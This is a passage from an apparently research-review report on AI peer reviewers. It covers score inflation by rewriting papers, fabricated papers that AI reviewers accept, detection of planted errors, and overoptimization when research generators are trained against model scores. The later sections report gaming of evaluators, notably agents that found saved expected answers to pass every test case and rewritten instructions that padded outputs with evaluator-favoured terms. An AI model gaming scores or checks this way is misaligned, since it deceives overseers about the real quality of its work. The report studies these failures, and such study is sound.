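Hatzel and colleagues also edited papers repeatedly, with much weaker results. Qwen3.6-35B acted as both editor and reviewer for ten rounds. When the prompt allowed only superficial edits, the score rose for 36% of the 984 papers, stayed the same for 42% and fell for 22%. Scores also change when unedited papers are scored again, so the edits account for only part of the 36%. Compared with that baseline, editing added 9 percentage points to the share of scores that rose and took 6 off the share that fell. The effect was small overall (a Cohen's d of 0.20) and somewhat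 larger for papers that had failed review (0.32).

Hatzel and colleagues expected a bigger effect from a third prompt, which allowed the editor to do anything that might get the paper accepted, including making up results. Scores rose for 36% of papers but fell for 28%, and the overall effect was not significant by their threshold. The editor rarely invented evidence. It mostly added material about methods, and they suggest that this may have introduced inconsistencies that lowered the score in the next review.

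### Why the gains differ in size

The headline figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked as they stand.

| Study | What the editor could change | How it chose a version | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | The whole paper | Took the only rewrite | Average gain of 0.45 on a 1–10 scale |
| Li and colleagues | The abstract | Kept the best-scoring abstract | Significant rise for about 38% of papers |
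| Yang and colleagues | Everything except the evidence | Kept a version only if its reviews improved | Average gain of 1.21 on a 1–10 scale |
| Hatzel and colleagues | The whole paper, superficial edits only | Kept every permitted edit | 36% up and 22% down, on a 1–5 scale |

The most important difference is probably how strongly each procedure selects for a higher score. Hatzel's editor carried every permitted edit into the next round, even if it had lowered the score, whereas Yang's agent discarded edits that lowered the score.

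For the same papers and the same reviewer, an editor that searches harder can produce a gain four times as large as a single rewrite does. Yang and colleagues give the cleanest evidence for this, because they ran several methods on the same subset of papers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite gained 0.33 points. An agent that had eight rounds, but used a fixed set of edits and no rule for rejecting bad versions, gained 0.90, and the full method gained 1.53. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were 0.25, 0.55 and 1.02. Li and colleagues used about 17 times their normal search budget on one paper that had resisted the normal search, and its rating rose by roughly another point.

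The gain also depends on how much of the paper is rewritten. In Yang's comparison, a method that searched for a better abstract and changed nothing else gained 0.46 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.27 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the full method.

The choice of papers also affects the result. Li's main figures come entirely from rejected papers, and Yang's from papers with middling scores, which have room to rise. About two thirds of Hatzel's papers had been accepted, and superficial edits had less than half as much effect on them as on the rejected ones (0.13 against 0.32).

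Better models may be harder to sway, which would shrink the problem, but they also write better edits. In Yang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was harder to sway than the older Claude Sonnet 4. In Baumann's experiment, rewrites by GPT-5.4 raised scores more than rewrites by GPT-5.1, whichever model reviewed them. The newest reviewers in the four studies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were available by the middle of 2026. None of the studies repeats its test on later models, so their figures may be too high or too low for the AI reviewers in use at the end of the year.

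### Author identity and cautious wording

Some experiments change a single feature instead of letting an editor revise the paper freely. The author's identity is a useful feature to test because it is not part of the research.

Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models score 500 abstracts from five fields on ten criteria. The models then scored the same abstracts with an invented CV for the first author attached, either impressive or weak. In a further experiment, Sajeva and Merialdo put a famous researcher's name on each of 1,000 abstracts. Weak CVs had the most consistent effect, lowering scores on many criteria. Famous names raised scores less consistently, and impressive CVs had the smallest effect. The smallest of the four models, Llama3-8B, was the least affected.

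These results call for some caution. Many abstracts already had the top mark on several criteria, which left no room for a rise. For the detailed analysis, Sajeva and Merialdo therefore looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. This makes the expected result more likely, because if adding any CV disturbs the scores a little, the lowest will tend to rise and the highest to fall. The experiments did not include an average CV or an unknown researcher's name as a control, which would have shown how much of the change was due to prestige. The models are also old (the most capable was Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and they scored only abstracts.

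*When AI reviews science* (2026) reports a similar effect for a newer model and complete manuscripts. Framing a paper as the work of prestigious authors raised GPT-5.1's score by 0.29 points. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of bias in AI reviewers, describes institutional prestige as the most consistently documented identity advantage in human peer review. Evidence on other kinds of identity is more mixed, and one analysis of 145 journals found no systematic disadvantage for women in ratings or editorial decisions. A conference can remove names and affiliations before the model reads the paper, but not the wording, so identity bias is one of the easier problems to deal with.

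*When AI reviews science* also compared each original paper with three versions that stated its key claims cautiously, neutrally or boldly. The cautious versions scored 0.39 points lower on average across two models, and the drop was about as large for top papers as for rejected ones. The neutral and bold versions scored about the same as the originals, so an author who already writes in an ordinary academic tone would seem to gain little by sounding bolder.

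This looks like a bias against careful scientists, but it could also be a response to weaker claims. "The method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", and a human expert might also rate a paper lower if its main finding were only a possibility. *Style over Substance?* tries to avoid this problem in one condition by asking for fewer hedging words only where the change leaves the strength and scope of each claim the same. This instruction is hard to follow because the strength of a claim often depends on those words.

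Baumann's rewritten papers are further evidence that hedging does not simply lower scores. The rewriting models added an average of 52 hedging words to each paper and removed 29, yet the ratings went up. The models also made many other changes, including adding more words of emphasis, so larger gains from those changes could have hidden a penalty for hedging.

### Do clearer papers deserve higher scores?

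One objection to all the rewriting experiments is that a clearer paper is a better paper. Conferences ask reviewers to judge clarity, and a reader who can follow an argument can more easily see that it is sound. If experts would also rate the edited papers higher, the AI reviewers' higher scores are not errors.

Baumann and colleagues accept that language models can make papers more readable, but reply that laundering happens without human oversight, involves no new experiments and optimises the text for the AI reviewer's preferences. They add that it makes papers more alike. The abstracts and introductions of their rewritten papers scored 6.5% higher than the originals on a measure of how similar the texts are to each other. These are good reasons to worry about laundering, but they don't answer the objection, because a rewrite can lack oversight, make papers more uniform and still deserve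 a higher score for clarity.

Li and colleagues have a more relevant reply. Rewriting the abstracts raised soundness scores more than presentation scores, and the rewritten abstracts were no more fluent than the originals. The most effective strategy made them slightly less fluent. They measured fluency by how easily an older language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the text. That is a poor measure of clarity for an expert, since a precise technical abstract can be hard to predict and still easy to understand.

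Yang and colleagues rely mainly on a detailed example. An AI reviewer first gave a paper 3 out of 10 and listed its use of only two datasets as a weakness. The edited version described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The new review repeated this phrase as a strength and still criticised the small number of datasets, but more mildly. The rating rose to 6, and the soundness score rose from 2 to 3 out of 4. Clearer writing is a poor explanation for the change in how the datasets were judged, because the first review had already noted that there were only two.

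Other parts of the same example are less convincing. The first review listed the lack of a computational cost analysis as a weakness. The editor added one to the discussion, and the complaint disappeared. Yang and colleagues count the missing analysis among the weaknesses that the edits hid without fixing, but a human reviewer might reasonably have dropped the complaint too. The editor also added a formal proposition that restated a known mathematical relationship. Neither addition involved new experiments, but both changed more than the wording.

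A small human check raises the same doubt about the whole study. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and edited papers, without knowing which was which, and judged whether the scientific content was the same. By the study's own threshold, it was the same in 20 pairs. The experimental set-up scored 1.93 out of 2 for preservation, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97, about halfway between "the same" and "materially different". Yang and colleagues treat the conclusions as a matter of presentation and take the result as support for their method. It seems more accurate to say that the edits kept the experiments fixed but often changed the conclusions drawn from them. That doesn't make the higher scores more deserved, because a careful expert might well lower the soundness score of a paper that makes stronger claims on the same evidence.

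In the closest comparison, Feld's experiment, professional editing raised economists' ratings by 0.4 points. A reward for clearer writing could therefore in principle explain all of Baumann's average gain, which is about the same size at 0.45, but only about a third of Yang's 1.21. The comparison is rough, because the students' papers may have had more room for improvement and a point may not mean the same on different scales.

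Only expert ratings of the edited papers would settle the matter, and none of the four rewriting studies includes them. Yang's three annotators judged whether the content had changed but not whether the paper had improved. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which human reviewers assess the original and edited versions of many papers, although they also describe such reviews as virtually impossible to run. Feld's design, in which no economist saw both versions of a paper, would also work here, with an AI reviewer rating the same versions as the experts.

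## Experiments that damage the science and leave the writing polished

Researchers can also reverse the rewriting experiment by damaging the science and keeping the writing as good as before. If an AI reviewer responds to substance, its score should fall. A reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would look perfect in a rewriting experiment, because no change of wording could raise its score, but it would fail this test.

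In these experiments, researchers invent a paper's results or make it contradict itself, so they already know that the new version is worse. Unlike the rewriting studies, the experiments therefore don't depend on expert ratings.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested papers with no real research behind them. Given a topic in AI research, GPT-5 made up experimental results, drew figures from them and wrote a complete paper. (Hatzel's editing model was also free to invent results, but rarely did.) Jiang and colleagues tried five ways of making the papers persuasive, separately and together, including exaggerated improvements, selective comparisons and a highly polished presentation. The generator received no reviews, so it could not tailor its papers to the reviewers as Yang's agent did. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1,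 scored each paper, and the team averaged their scores.

To turn scores into decisions, Jiang and colleagues had the same three models review 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. With a threshold of 7, the models would accept roughly the same share of papers as the conference did, about 32%. Jiang and colleagues also used a looser threshold of 6.67, and estimated that the conference had accepted at least half of the papers with that score or higher.

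Depending on the strategy, the models accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers at the threshold of 7, and between 49% and 82% at 6.67. The often-quoted 82% is the result for one strategy, exaggerated improvements, at the looser threshold. Liu and colleagues point out that it is an outcome of AI review, not a conference's acceptance rate. The results at 7 are more informative because they can be compared with those for real submissions. Papers using the least successful strategy were accepted about as often as real papers, and those using the most successful were accepted twice as often.

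These percentages are sensitive to the exact threshold. An average of three whole-number scores moves in steps of a third, and the two thresholds are only one step apart, which is a one-point change from one reviewer. Switching between them changes the most successful strategy's percentage from 67% to 82%. In the team's simulations, a sample of 200 papers estimated the threshold only to within about 0.26 points, which is nearly as large as the difference between the two thresholds.

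The abstract that Jiang and colleagues published at the ACL 2026 conference gives the highest acceptance rate as 18%, but no strategy falls below 32% in the full text's results table. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* covers a submission with the same acceptance figures. It lists no raw reviews, generated papers or calibration data among the submitted files, so outsiders could not check the figures from those files.

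If the figures are right, these models accept invented results. BadScientist had no human reviewers, so the figures don't show whether a careful expert with only the manuscript would have rejected those results. Liu and colleagues cite an audit that checked AI-generated research for hidden methodological failures. Its accuracy was 53.7% from the manuscript alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% with the files from the research process. BadScientist's AI reviewers are also much older than the models now in use.

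### Concerns that do not lower the score

Depending on the strategy, at least one of the three models raised integrity concerns about 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers. o3 raised most of these concerns, but it still gave acceptance-level scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. Under some strategies, o4-mini gave such scores to every paper it flagged, but it flagged no more than 8% of papers, so its percentages are based on only a few cases.

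Jiang and colleagues call this "concern-acceptance conflict". It is a serious problem for anyone who uses the rating without reading the review. It persisted when they told the models to check for fabrication as part of the review. The models then raised concerns about 86% of papers, up from 57%, but the acceptance rate at the threshold of 7 also rose, from 28% to 44%.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between noticing a flaw and acting on it, using newer models and a better-controlled test. The researchers took experiment designs from machine-learning papers chosen for oral or spotlight presentations at leading conferences. A language model then added one methodological flaw to each design, such as giving one of the compared methods an advantage. The median edit changed only 2% of the text.

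In the most relevant version of the test, models scored the sound and flawed designs separately, from 0 to 100. The best model, Claude Opus 5, gave the sound design a higher average score in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs (counting ties as half), while guessing would give 50%. Models did better when they saw both designs side by side. Opus 5 picked the sound design whichever order they were shown in for 77.9% of all 1,858 pairs, compared with 43% for the older Opus 4.6 and 25% for guessing.

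Two features of the benchmark make the models look worse than they are. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had found easy. They also kept some pairs without a real and consequential flaw, which they estimated at 14% after people with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample. If Opus 5 is right half the time on those pairs, its accuracy in separate scoring is about 72% on the valid pairs, compared with 68.8% on all pairs.

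When models preferred the flawed design, they often treated extra detail as a sign of rigour, or common practice as a sign of validity. One model noticed that a flawed design used leaked information, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. On a set of harder pairs, two models did better when told that one design contained a flaw. The models could recognise many of the flaws, but did not give them enough weight in an open-ended judgement.

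Conference ratings may also have little room to fall. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty recent models review submissions to ICLR 2027, which uses a scale of 1 to 4. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample, so adding a flaw to a paper could hardly lower its rating.

### Finding planted errors

In most experiments of this kind, researchers ignore the score and check whether the review mentions the planted error. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which researchers put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found 7 of the errors.

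Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics or the general argument, and ranged from subtle (a changed second decimal) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). Each paper had one clean copy and three damaged ones, with at most four errors each.

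The choice of model made the largest difference. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small models built for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. One of these had been trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, so learning to write like a reviewer evidently didn't teach it to find errors.

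Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. GPT-5.5 again found the most, 71, and a commercial reviewing tool found the fewest, 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information that a reader would need. From one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. Leaving things out may be the easiest way to fool reviewers that respond mainly to what is on the page.

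Detection rates were much lower in *ProReviewer* (2026), which used 115 papers from the collection used in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026). Each paper contained one error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system listed the error among the paper's weaknesses in 27% of cases, and the reviewer from AI Scientist-v2 did so in 21%. Sometimes the best system recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. That system ran on a small model, so its 27% is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

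### How the review system changes detection

The steps a system takes before it writes a review can matter, as well as the model. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Imitation* with 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers. They first altered random passages, but some changes affected a central claim and others a trivial detail. They therefore had a language model map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depended on one another, and planted contradictions at different distances from the main claims. They put each contradiction in a separate copy of the paper.

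Their review system has Claude Sonnet 4 go through the main text in three passes, first to outline the paper, then to take detailed critical notes, and finally to write the review. It produced four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as found if any of the four identified it. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three existing systems. Like the other systems, it found fewer contradictions as they moved further from the main claims.

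The existing systems ran on GPT models, so part of the gap could come from the choice of model. To check, Teo and colleagues moved one of them to Claude Sonnet 4. Its detection rate rose considerably, but the three-pass system still did much better. They also stopped the older system from cutting long papers short, so some of its improvement may come from being given the whole paper rather than from the better model.

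Zubeldia and colleagues varied the instructions and tools given to each model. In astrophysics, 978 lines of detailed instructions raised Gemini's detection rate from 11.9% to 37.3% and Claude's from 36.7% to 53.3%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. With the same instructions, Claude found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also run code and look up papers.

Skepthical, a system tested by its own developers, always retrieves the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already had better knowledge of that literature. Tools seem to help most when they supply something the model lacks.

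*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference also got better error detection from a purpose-built system than from its underlying model. But extra material doesn't always help. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), giving models a paper's figures along with its text slightly raised their scores and reduced the number of errors they found. The models also described figures they had never received.

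### False alarms

A reviewer that objects to everything will find most planted errors. In Litvak's experiment, one version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors but made 704 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check them. Pooling several systems caught the most errors, but it would also combine their false alarms.

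*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible errors, both too complex to settle.

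Jiang and colleagues measured both rates in one experiment. They gave models 50 real ICLR submissions and 50 fabricated papers and asked them to flag any that seemed to contain fabricated or unsupported material.

| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, flagging only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o3, flagging as part of a review | 82% | 45% | 67% |
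| o4-mini, flagging only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, flagging only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

o3 flagged nearly all the fabricated papers, but it also flagged most of the real ones, so its detection rate alone is misleading. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 50 are fabricated. At these rates, o3 would flag 49 of the fabricated papers and 798 of the real ones. About 6% of its flags would be right, compared with 5% if the conference flagged papers at random.

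A high detection rate doesn't have to bring this many false alarms. Most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies. The team checked each objection before counting it as false, so systems weren't penalised for finding genuine faults in the preprints. However, language models did much of the checking, and the team compared its procedure with a human annotator's judgement on only one paper.

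A low rating for a damaged paper is just as hard to interpret if the reviewer rates intact papers harshly. Guo compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 on 183 random ICLR 2027 submissions. The share rated on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5, and no paper moved up. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 could therefore look like better detection of bad papers.

Most of the newer version's criticisms had a basis in the papers. In a related comparison, it listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for the older version. A third model judged that the text supported 83% of the newer version's weaknesses and 87% of the older one's. But real weaknesses don't always justify rejection. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a rating below the acceptance level to 16 of 20 award-winning papers that it didn't recognise.

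### Planted flaws and natural ones

The detection rate depends heavily on how hard researchers make the errors to find. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and he had to delete information to make the test harder. He also spread the errors evenly across categories, although nobody knows how common each type is in published psychology papers. If reviewers are worst at finding the most common type, a score of 71 out of 100 overstates how well they would do on those papers.

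A reviewer might also notice a planted error because the text reads awkwardly, without following the argument. When Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of their planted contradictions, raters judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences.

Natural errors do seem to be harder to find. Teo and colleagues ran the same systems on withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong. Their three-pass system raised a similar problem in 26% of cases and exactly the same problem in 16%, far below the 70% it achieved for contradictions in main claims. Other differences probably contributed to the drop. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine-learning papers. Some of the authors' explanations were also too vague to match with confidence.

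Few of these studies show how many of the same errors human reviewers would have found. The people who checked the *Tampered ML* pairs knew that one design in each pair contained a planted flaw, so their answers don't measure how well an ordinary reviewer would do. The evidence on human reviewers is limited, but *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

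## What happens when research is searched for or trained against a model's score

A developer can raise the scores a model gives to research without anyone trying to mislead the model. Suppose an AI system proposes research ideas in answer to a question, and a second model rates each idea from 1 to 10. The developer can choose the ideas with the highest ratings, edit ideas to raise their ratings, or train the system to propose ideas that rate higher. All three put selection pressure on the ideas.

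The simplest method is best-of-N selection. For example, the generator writes 20 ideas, the evaluator rates them, and the developer keeps the top one. The generator does not change, so the winner is an idea it could have written anyway. As the best-of-20 calculation showed, the winner's score usually overstates its quality.

In a revision loop, the generator revises an idea using the evaluator's comments. If the comments describe the idea as vague, the generator adds detail, the evaluator rates the new version, and the developer keeps it if the rating has risen. After ten rounds, the idea may be very different from anything the generator would have written at first. Developers can also revise the generator's instructions. If adding "explain why existing methods fail" raises the average rating, they keep that instruction in the prompt, and it affects every later idea.

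In reinforcement learning, the rating is the reward. The generator writes perhaps eight ideas for each of several hundred questions. The training algorithm compares each idea's rating with the average for that question, then adjusts the generator's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it is more likely to write ideas like those rated above average.

Suppose 1 idea in 100 contains a phrase that the evaluator overrates. A batch of 20 ideas has an 18% chance of containing it, and so does the next batch. A training group of eight ideas has an 8% chance, so with one group for each of 400 questions, about 31 groups would contain the phrase. Training on each of those groups makes the phrase slightly more common, so later groups contain it more often. By the end of training, most ideas might include it.

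The most detailed measurements of these effects come from chatbots, contracts and computer code, where researchers can collect many more judgements than they can for research. This section starts with those results, then covers the smaller number of experiments that trained generators of research ideas, plans and papers.

### Choosing among answers to one question

In Landesberg's chatbot study, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings was 0.47 overall, which many teams would accept, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The study also tested best-of-N selection with four answers per prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect chooser would have made over a random choice. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 32% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

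The main reason for the shortfall is the low correlation between scores and quality among answers to the same prompt. If scores and quality followed bell curves, a correlation that low would yield 27% of the possible gain. Ties probably account for some of the remaining shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale of 0 to 100, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score about two thirds of the time. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If they all tie for the top score, the developer has to choose at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74.

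When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. This was an easier task, with two answers instead of four, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

For other models, on a sample of 500 prompts, the correlation within prompts ranged from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2, and selection achieved between 19% and 69% of the possible gain. However, in a pilot where all four answers came from the same generator, selection achieved only 2% of the possible gain, even though the overall correlation was 0.70. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the estimate is rough, but the same situation arises when one idea generator writes 20 answers to a question.

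An easy test set can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four answers. An evaluator of research ideas could likewise look reliable on a mixture of good ideas and nonsense but still be poor at choosing among the good ones.

### When the score keeps rising and quality falls

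Best-of-N selection with a weak evaluator usually gains little, but stronger selection pressure can make the outputs worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for reward models, which learn to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used the smaller models' scores to optimise a language model's answers to general instructions, by either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

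The smaller model's score kept rising, while the score from the large reference model rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the reference score followed this formula:

gain in reference score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the distance that optimisation has moved the outputs from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant *α* sets the initial rate of improvement, and *β* sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

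The regressional variant of Goodhart's law would not produce this fall if the errors followed a bell curve. Gao and colleagues point out that either the errors had a different distribution or another variant contributed to the fall. But the reference was a model, so the experiment does not establish that people would have seen the same fall.

Later studies have extended the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and asked how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

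√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues also cite evidence of the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

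*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy among the best responses matters more than its average accuracy. If so, an evaluator that can tell good ideas from bad, but not excellent from good, would become less useful as training improves the ideas.

Rubric graders have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions, ResearchQA. The score from Claude peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. When the team left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, the score from Claude still fell by 18 or 16 points respectively, compared with 21.5 points when they used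 all the criteria. This experiment is closer to research than Gao's, but the model answered questions rather than proposing studies, and the reference scores again came from a model.

### Loops that rewrite instructions

Revision loops can go wrong even when no model's weights change. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automatic loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In each loop, one model rewrites an agent's instructions, an evaluator scores the agent's work, and changes that raise the score are kept. The instructions for an idea generator could go wrong in similar ways, though none of the tasks Wahi describes is research.

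In one case, the rewritten instructions told the agent to fill its explanations with terms that the evaluator favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. In another, agents with access to files found saved copies of the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in a test, including one that no honest answer could pass. Without access to those files, the pass rate was 68.1%.

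Wahi also tried to improve an evaluator that rated code from 1 to 5. Its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If the 54 include those 15, as seems likely, the evaluator matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

One explanation is tuning too closely to the first 15 directories. But senior engineers rated those 15, while a model tuned to imitate the engineers rated the other 39, so some of the mismatches may be that model's mistakes.

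Rewriting the rubric did not help. The first version matched 25 of the 54 ratings. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the scores for known defects and added step-by-step checks, but the number of matches stayed between 23 and 25. In the sixth round, the rubric stayed the same but the evaluator had to write its reasons before its score. Matches rose to 28, and the average error fell to 0.57 points, from 0.67 in the first round. Wahi concludes that making the evaluator follow a fixed order works better than giving it more advice, although a gain of three matches over the first version is modest evidence.

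Wahi's solution was to stop letting the evaluator approve changes on its own. A proposed change to the instructions must first pass automatic, rule-based checks. It can add only a limited number of examples and edits, can't tell the agent to read files or run commands, and must keep the output in the required format. The evaluator can reject a change that passes these checks, but it can't approve one that fails. The system also reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. In about 50 rounds, the safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate had fallen.

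Fixed rules work only for failures that a rule can describe. A limit on edits would not detect an explanation that merely sounds better. A program could check whether a research paper's numbers match its result files, but there is no comparable test of whether an idea is important.

### Weights, selection and prompts compared

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) examines the idea that reinforcement learning is the riskiest of the three methods because it can change a generator the most. The analysis is mathematical and includes no new experiments on language models. Best-of-N selection, which chooses among *n* outputs, can produce a KL divergence of at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 2.0 for 20 ideas and 5.9 for 1,000. Training has no such limit unless the developer sets one, and limiting the length of a prompt does not usefully limit how much behaviour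 changes.

The harm depends on where the evaluator makes its mistakes as well as on distance. If it overrates a phrase that already appears in 1 idea in 100, selection will quickly favour ideas that contain the phrase. If the phrase appears in 1 idea in a million, a sample of 20 ideas will almost never include it, but training might reach it through many small changes. If the evaluator gives every idea two points too many, no method does any harm, because the ranking is still correct.

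The methods also differ in how long a mistake lasts and how easily people can see it. A bad choice in best-of-N selection affects one output. A bad instruction affects every later output, but people can read it and remove it. A mistake in training also affects every later output, and the resulting changes to the weights are hard to interpret.

A safeguard for one method may therefore not work for another. A penalty on KL divergence directly limits how far a model's behaviour can change, whereas a limit on prompt edits restricts only the text, and a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially. Wahi argues that all three methods need evidence of quality that is independent of the score.

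### Research generators trained on model scores

For research generators, experts can provide that independent evidence. The paper-writing system in *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), trained on an AI reviewer's scores, had a more basic problem because it made up its experimental results to save time, so the reward could not depend on whether a method worked. The system wrote three versions of each paper, and training favoured the highest-scoring version over the lowest. Its papers averaged 5.36 in simulated reviews, compared with 5.24 for preprints by human authors and 5.69 for accepted papers, but simulated reviews were also what the training rewarded.

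Three later teams asked experts to judge their trained models' output. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write research plans. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) and *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to propose research ideas.

| Study | Source of the reward | What experts compared | Result |
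|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | A rubric grader | Plans from the model before and after training | Preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons |
| Salimi and colleagues | Three agents that check for a match with a published method | The trained model's pick of ten ideas, and ideas from the untrained model | Novelty 3.43 against 2.83; effectiveness 3.38 against 2.93; feasibility 3.13 against 3.29 (out of 5) |
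| Gu and colleagues | A model of one researcher's taste, plus quality checks | Ideas from the trained model and from GPT-4.1 | Two researchers preferred the trained model's idea in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs |

Goel's study has the strongest evidence. Language models extracted a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each of thousands of published papers. The generator wrote a plan from the goal alone, and a copy of the untrained model graded the plan against the rubric. In early runs the plans became much longer, so the team limited them to 750 words.

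The grader's scores rose throughout training. The team also tracked scores from Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used in the reward, and these stopped keeping pace with the grader's after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. The team therefore used the version from step 100.

Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 machine-learning goals. On average, they gave the trained model's plans 7.9 out of 10 and the untrained model's 7.3. They thought the trained model's plan was sounder in 72.5% of comparisons, but more feasible in only 36.4% and clearer to carry out in 43.7%. The grader had rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude had rated them as decreasingly so. Training thus improved the plans overall but made them more complicated, a fault that the grader's ratings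 did not reflect. The experts saw no plans from after step 120, so it is unknown whether they would also have noticed a decline.

Salimi and colleagues rewarded an idea during training if it matched the main method of a published paper on the same question. Some ideas became too long or too vague, and others were left unfinished, so that the evaluator filled in the missing idea itself and then rewarded it. The team tried more than 50 prompts for the evaluator before replacing it with three agents that discuss each idea. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, 85% of the first evaluator's rewards were correct, compared with 100% of the final version's, but the final version missed 70% of the ideas that deserved a reward. This may be acceptable in training, because a false reward teaches the wrong behaviour while a missed one mainly slows learning.

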